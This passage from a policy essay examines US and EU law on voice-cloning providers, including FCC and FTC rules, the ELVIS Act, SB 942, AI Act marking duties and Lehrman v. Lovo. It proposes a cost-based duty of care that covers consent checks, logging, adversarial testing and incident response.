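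| FTC impersonation rule (US, 2024) | People who pose as a business or government agency | Don't do so | No mark required |
| ELVIS Act (Tennessee, 2024) | Users of a voice, and makers of some tools | Have the speaker's permission | No mark required |
| NO FAKES Act (US, bill) | Makers of replicas and of some tools, and platforms | Have permission; remove replicas after notice | No mark required |
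| SB 942 (California) | Developers of systems with over a million monthly users | Add a hidden mark and offer a free reader | Yes, as far as technically feasible |
| AI Act, Article 50(2) (EU) | Developers of generative systems | Mark the output and make the mark detectable | Yes, as far as technically feasible |

None of these sets out how a provider should check a speaker's consent. The EU's data protection law comes closest, because a recording of someone's voice is personal data and a company needs a legal ground to process it. But it doesn't specify a live phrase, a voice match or any other test.

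### Callers, impersonators and toolmakers in the United States

Less than three weeks after the Biden robocall, the FCC (2024) ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a law on unwanted calls. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that robocalls with AI voices remain legal, subject to the same restrictions as other artificial or recorded voices, although the FCC's press release announced that the ruling made them illegal. A telemarketer, for example, needs written consent from the person called. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), the restrictions apply even if a live agent controls the voice during the call.

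The rule requires consent from the person who answers the phone, not from the person whose voice the caller uses, so a company could call willing customers in a stolen voice without breaking this rule. The ruling also places no duty on whoever supplied the voice software. It mainly gives state attorneys general another way to pursue callers, who in fraud cases are already breaking the law.

Since April 2024, a rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has banned posing as a government agency or a business, including a business's officers. The rule lets the commission go straight to court for refunds and penalties. It therefore covers a fraudster who calls in a chief executive's voice but not one who calls in the voice of the victim's daughter.

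In February 2024 the commission proposed to close that gap by covering the impersonation of any individual. It also proposed to make companies liable for supplying goods or services if they know, or have reason to know, that a customer will use them for unlawful impersonation. This would have been the most direct federal rule on voice-cloning providers, but the commission does not appear to have finalized it.

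The commission can still use its general power over unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Consumer Reports argued in 2025 that cloning products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law. The argument fits the definition well, since people whose voices are cloned can't avoid the injury by choosing a better provider. No court seems to have ruled on this argument.

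Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives people a property right in their voice, real or simulated. It allows lawsuits against anyone who knowingly publishes an unauthorised copy, or who distributes a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. A general cloning service can argue that most of its customers clone their own voices or licensed ones, so the clause on tools probably affects only those built for unauthorised copying, such as a downloadable model of one singer's voice.

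The NO FAKES bill in Congress contains a similar limit. Its 2025 version would create a national right over digital replicas of a person's voice and appearance, and would ban offering products designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas of particular people. Platforms would have to remove replicas after a complaint. Sharma and colleagues, who still listed it as a bill in 2026, note that voice actors and private individuals often lack the lawyers and platform cooperation that famous people can draw on. A right that its owner has to enforce by suing also does little for people who have been tricked into wiring money to a stranger.

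California's SB 942 applies directly to developers from 2 August 2026, after a 2025 amendment delayed its January start. Image, video and audio from a covered system must carry a hidden disclosure that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation, and the company must give the public a free tool that reads it. Attackers can use such a tool to check whether their edits have removed the disclosure, but the company may restrict access if queries put its system at demonstrable risk. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of noncompliance counts as a separate violation.

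The amendment also covers some distributors of open-weight models. From January 2027, a website that hosts generative systems for download may not knowingly offer one that fails to add the required disclosures. Users could still turn off the marking after downloading a system, as researchers have done with Chatterbox.

### The European marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks in synthetic audio and to make the audio detectable as artificial. The European Commission (2026) explains in its July guidelines that a mark without a working means of detection doesn't comply. The duty also covers genuine recordings that an AI system alters beyond standard editing, and content that mixes human and synthetic material. A recording with one replaced sentence can therefore need a mark, and so can the output of voice conversion.

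Two exceptions could limit this. A tool that only assists with standard editing is exempt, and some speech enhancers may qualify even though a few of them erase other companies' watermarks. The guidelines also make exceptions for fleeting real-time sessions, and these may affect live voice conversion on calls.

Companies outside the EU must comply if people use their output there, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* notes that the marking duty applies to AI systems, not to the models inside them. Someone who publishes only a speech model's parameters may therefore have no such duty, while a company that builds an app on them does. An open-source licence doesn't exempt a complete system.

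The duty applied to new systems from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December, a deadline that passed only days ago. Paul, Weiss lists 2 February 2027 as the date for making watermark detection work across companies.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, as Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) reports. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower figure for small and mid-sized ones.

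#### How robust a mark has to be

The law requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", but allows companies to take account of cost, the type of content and the state of the art. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out a procedure for meeting these requirements. Because no single technique meets all four, signatories add both digitally signed metadata and an inaudible watermark to an audio file.

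Metadata and watermarks fail in different circumstances. Metadata can carry detailed information that nobody can alter unnoticed, but it is lost when someone re-records the sound or saves it in a format without metadata. A watermark is embedded in the sound itself. Playing a clip over a telephone line always removes the metadata, so only the watermark can help against fraudulent calls.

It is hard to say how much robustness is "technically feasible", because voice conversion has made detection no better than guessing for every published scheme tested against it. A regulator could use the distinction Liu and colleagues draw in their work on the THRIVE watermark, where noise, filtering, resampling and compression are normal conditions under which a mark should stay readable, and deliberate re-creation of the speech is an attack. The regulator could reasonably require current watermarks to survive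 the normal conditions. For re-creation, it could at most require companies today to test their watermarks and publish the results, since even THRIVE's detection rate varied widely with the software used.

The code is weaker on who does the testing, because signatories may rely on their own documented tests until recognised benchmarks exist. The authorities can review these tests, but developers' own tests have a poor record in this field. Signing the code doesn't prove compliance, so an authority could still find that a signatory's watermark falls short of the legal requirements.

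### A safeguards test already in EU law

The July amendment contains a second rule that matters for voice cloning, although legislators wrote it mainly to address "nudification" apps. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate realistic sexual material of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The ban covers audio, including realistic depictions of someone's voice, according to the European Union's explanatory text. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

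A company breaks the ban if it intends its system to make such material. It also breaks it if three conditions hold together:

- The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design or functions.
- Users can get that result without significant technical modification.
- The company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

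Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent misuse or make it sufficiently less likely. They must also account for foreseeable ways of getting around them. If people still get around them, the provider must respond as far as is reasonable given how it released the system, including whether the release was open source.

A cloning service that accepts anyone's voice and any text could meet all three conditions. It would then need real protection against sexual audio of real people, most obviously a text filter and a consent check. The rule doesn't cover the use of cloned voices to ask for money, but it shows that legislators can require providers to address adaptive misuse without demanding perfect safeguards. Most of its wording would work just as well for fraud.

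### Lehrman v. Lovo

The best-known lawsuit against a voice-cloning company concerns the company's own use of two actors' voices. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage say they were told that Lovo would use their recordings only for internal and academic research. They allege that Lovo trained its voice generator on the recordings and sold clones of their voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". Customers used the clones in podcasts and advertisements.

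On 10 July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed part of the case. The actors had relied on federal trademark and copyright law, on New York law and on their contracts with Lovo. Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, a law professor's commentary, describes which claims survived:

| Claim | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continued |
| New York consumer protection law | Continued |
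| New York right of publicity (control over commercial use of one's identity) | Continued |
| Federal trademark law | Dismissed |
| Copyright in clones that imitate the voice | Dismissed |
| Copyright in recordings used for training | Accounts differ |

The BBC's *Federal judge says voice-over artists' AI lawsuit can move forward* reports that the training claims would go ahead, while Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025) says the judge allowed the actors to amend them. The actors filed an amended complaint three weeks later, and Lovo again asked the judge to dismiss it.

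The judge never got to decide, because Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a company is wound up and its assets sold. He paused the case on 28 May 2026, less than three weeks before the hearing. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224. The suit was a proposed class action, so that sum might have had to compensate many actors and pay the lawyers.

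The 2025 ruling helps people whose voices a company takes for its own products, at least in states with laws like New York's. It doesn't settle whether a company is liable when a customer clones a stranger's voice and commits fraud with it. Courts also have yet to settle whether Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for what their users post, protects a company whose own model generated the audio.

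### Why providers might be held responsible

A provider can often act against misuse more easily than anyone else. A check that requires reading out an unpredictable phrase takes an honest customer a few seconds, and the provider needs to build it only once. Speakers have no comparable way to protect recordings that are already public.

Providers can also foresee the misuse. Their own terms forbid impersonation, and some put cloning behind a paywall after people abused it. A provider with a million customers can expect some to attempt fraud, even though it doesn't know which ones. Laws often rest on this kind of statistical prediction, for example when they require pharmacies to control access to drugs that a few buyers would resell.

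The stronger argument from profit is that fast, unchecked cloning attracts honest customers, and the provider keeps that revenue while strangers bear the losses from fraud. If the provider had to pay for some of those losses, it would have a reason to spend money on preventing them. The simpler argument, that providers profit from the fraudsters themselves, is weaker. ElevenLabs earned $1 from the magician who made the Biden robocall, and fraudsters' subscriptions are probably a negligible part of any large provider's income.

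### Why their responsibility might be limited

Courts are traditionally reluctant to make one person pay for another's deliberate wrongdoing, and the fraudster chooses to commit the crime. This objection to holding providers liable is weaker when they can foresee the fraud, but it still applies. A telephone company can foresee that criminals will make calls, yet few people think it should repay every victim. Its responsibility seems to depend on whether it failed to take a precaution that would have helped. This supports a duty of care for providers, but not a requirement that they insure the public against all voice fraud.

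Displacement is a more serious objection, since refused fraudsters may use another service or a free model. But it is a weaker objection to an industry-wide rule than to one provider acting alone. As an invented example, suppose a provider refuses 80% of fraudulent requests, and of the people it refuses, 60% get a clone from a competitor, 20% use a free model and the rest give up. Acting alone, the provider prevents 16% of the fraud. If every competitor had the same check, and a third of the people who would have gone to a competitor used a free model instead while the others gave up, the figure would rise to 48%. Whatever the actual shares, a common rule always removes at least some of the alternatives. It also protects careful providers from losing honest customers to careless ones.

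A rule that the speaker must read out a phrase can shut out people with good reasons to clone a voice, such as patients who can no longer speak or a documentary maker re-creating a voice from the 1940s with the family's approval. Satire of living politicians is harder to accommodate, because the target will rarely consent. The ELVIS Act exempts uses that the US Constitution protects as free speech, and the EU's code has separate provisions for disclosing artistic works. Software that compares two recordings can't weigh such distinctions, though a judge can after the event.

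Identity checks also reduce privacy. If one cloning request in 10,000 is fraudulent, checking everyone's passport means collecting 9,999 honest people's documents for each fraudster, who may well use a stolen passport. Voice matching creates sensitive data too. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act covers voiceprints, and Sharma and colleagues note that it requires companies to say how long they will keep voiceprints and when they will destroy them. That requirement is hard to reconcile with storing banned users' voices indefinitely to recognise them later.

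Fixed costs are hardest on small developers. A firm with Lovo's assets could hardly afford round-the-clock reviewers. Developers of open-weight models can't suspend users after release, so if they had to pay for every later misuse, most would presumably stop publishing. Fraudsters could still use the models they already had, and honest users would lose future models too.

### A duty that depends on what a safeguard achieves

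Between full liability and none lies a duty of reasonable care. A traditional way to define it is that a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. For a safeguard against fraudulent cloning, the condition is

C < n × L × b(1 − s).

C is the yearly cost of the safeguard, including the burden on honest users. The provider receives n fraudulent requests a year, each of which would cause harm L on average. As in the displacement formula, b is the share of these requests that the safeguard stops, and s is the share of refused attackers who succeed elsewhere.

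Suppose a provider receives a million cloning requests a year, and 100 of them are fraudulent and lead to a loss of $5,000 each. A consent check that stops 80% of the fraudulent requests prevents $20,000 of losses if 95% of the refused fraudsters succeed elsewhere, and $200,000 if half do. If the check takes each honest customer 30 seconds, it takes about 8,300 hours in total, worth roughly $125,000 at $15 an hour. The losses prevented exceed that cost only in the second case. But a fraudster can use one clone for many calls, and if each clone led to ten thefts instead of one, the check would be worthwhile in both cases.

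The same calculation shows why a heavier check should be selective. An identity check that costs $2 per request would cost $2 million if applied to every request. If the provider could pick out the riskiest 2% of requests, and those included half of the fraudulent ones, checking only these would cost $40,000. Suppose each clone led to one theft, and the check stopped 80% of the fraudulent requests it covered, but half of the thefts it stopped happened elsewhere instead. The check would then prevent $100,000 of losses.

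Nobody knows the real values of b and s for any large provider, and a law that requires only safeguards with a demonstrated effect would impose no duty on a provider that never tests anything. The duty therefore has to include testing, and a provider that leaves out a safeguard its competitors commonly use should have to explain why. Uncertainty also puts providers at risk, because a court that looks back at a terrible case may find almost any missing precaution unreasonable. Providers therefore need a published list of measures that are normally enough to meet the duty, updated regularly as attacks change.

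#### Consent

For an ordinary instant clone, a provider taking reasonable care would now at least have the speaker read an unpredictable phrase, check that the speaker's voice matches the voice to be cloned, and run a synthetic-speech detector on the consent recording. Relying on a ticked box is no longer defensible, since several providers do more than that at low cost. The provider should record the speaker through its own website or app where it can.

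The law could require providers above a certain size to offer a human review, within a fixed time, to people who can't complete a spoken check. Smaller companies could share a review service, much as the EU's code lets them rely on outside suppliers for watermarking.

Providers should be able to show how often fakes pass their consent checks, and they should ask for more evidence when a request looks risky, but the law can't reasonably require them to catch every fake.

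#### Logging

A provider should be able to trace a clip to the account used to make it, which requires a record of the requested text, the time and the voice used. The provider can keep this record without letting its staff read customers' scripts. It could encrypt the log, search it only in response to a legal request or a documented complaint, and delete it after a set period.

How long providers should keep logs is a trade-off between helping investigators and protecting privacy. In the Biden robocall case, investigators had the main names within about two and a half weeks, so a few months would have been ample. Cross-border investigations take longer, but each additional month of logs exposes more private material if someone breaks in. A reasonable compromise is to delete routine entries early and keep those that concern a reported clip.

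#### Adversarial testing

Providers should have outsiders attack their safeguards before release and after major changes. The tests should include all three levels of attacker, and the results should give the threshold and the number of attempts. To test a consent check, testers should submit voice clones made with other services.

Such a test needn't be large. If testers submit n independent fakes and none gets through, the true pass rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Sixty failed attempts show that the rate is probably under 5%, and 300 show that it is probably under 1%, for the kinds of fake tried. Neither figure covers an attacker who uses a better generator next year, so testers have to repeat the test.

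Providers' terms can hinder such tests, so a duty to test should come with protection for researchers who use consenting speakers and report their findings privately before making them public. Regulators could publish the pass rates without the methods.

#### Incident response

A provider that responds quickly can prevent the next fraudulent call, though it can't recall a clip that has already been sent. It can disable the cloned voice, preserve the logs, look for other accounts that use the same voice or payment card, and warn the person whose voice was cloned. To do this, it needs a reporting channel with staff who can act within hours, including at weekends, and whom banks and police can reach directly.

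A sensible duty for open-weight developers would focus more on what they do before release. The EU's test for sexual material similarly considers how a company released its system.

### Sharing duties with telephone companies, banks and platforms

Voice fraud passes through several companies, and each can do something the others can't. The voice-cloning provider sees the cloning request, the telephone company knows where the call entered its network, and the bank sees the payment. If the fraudster runs an open-weight model, only the telephone company and the bank are involved.

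Telephone companies are best placed to verify the displayed number and trace calls back, and they can do both whether or not the voice is real. Asking them to scan the content of calls is much more intrusive, because software would have to run on everyone's private conversations. Where clones are rare, most alarms would also be false. An optional service on the customer's own phone would raise fewer objections.

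Banks have the last chance to stop a payment. They can delay unusual transfers to new recipients and call the customer back on a known number, which works against human impersonators as well as clones. Their incentive to do so depends on who bears the loss. US federal rules generally make a bank refund transfers that a customer didn't authorise, but not those that a fraudster persuaded the customer to make. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most victims of such fraud up to £85,000 for domestic transfers. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect money.

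Platforms matter more for fake political recordings and stolen voices than for phone fraud. They can preserve watermarks and metadata when they compress an upload, check for them with the available readers, and respond to complaints. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect and display standard provenance data and forbid them to strip it out.

A duty on providers to compensate victims would be harder to apply than any of these, because most victims have no recording and can't prove which generator the caller used. A victim who could prove it might still find that the company, like Lovo, has no assets. From 9 December 2026 the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not money that someone was tricked into sending.

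A more practical system would have a regulator enforce the provider's duty of care, with fines that don't depend on tracing a particular theft, and have banks reimburse victims promptly. If the clip survives and is traced to a provider that skipped a basic check, the bank could recover part of its loss from that provider. A bank is far better able than its customer to pay for the forensic work and sue a large company.
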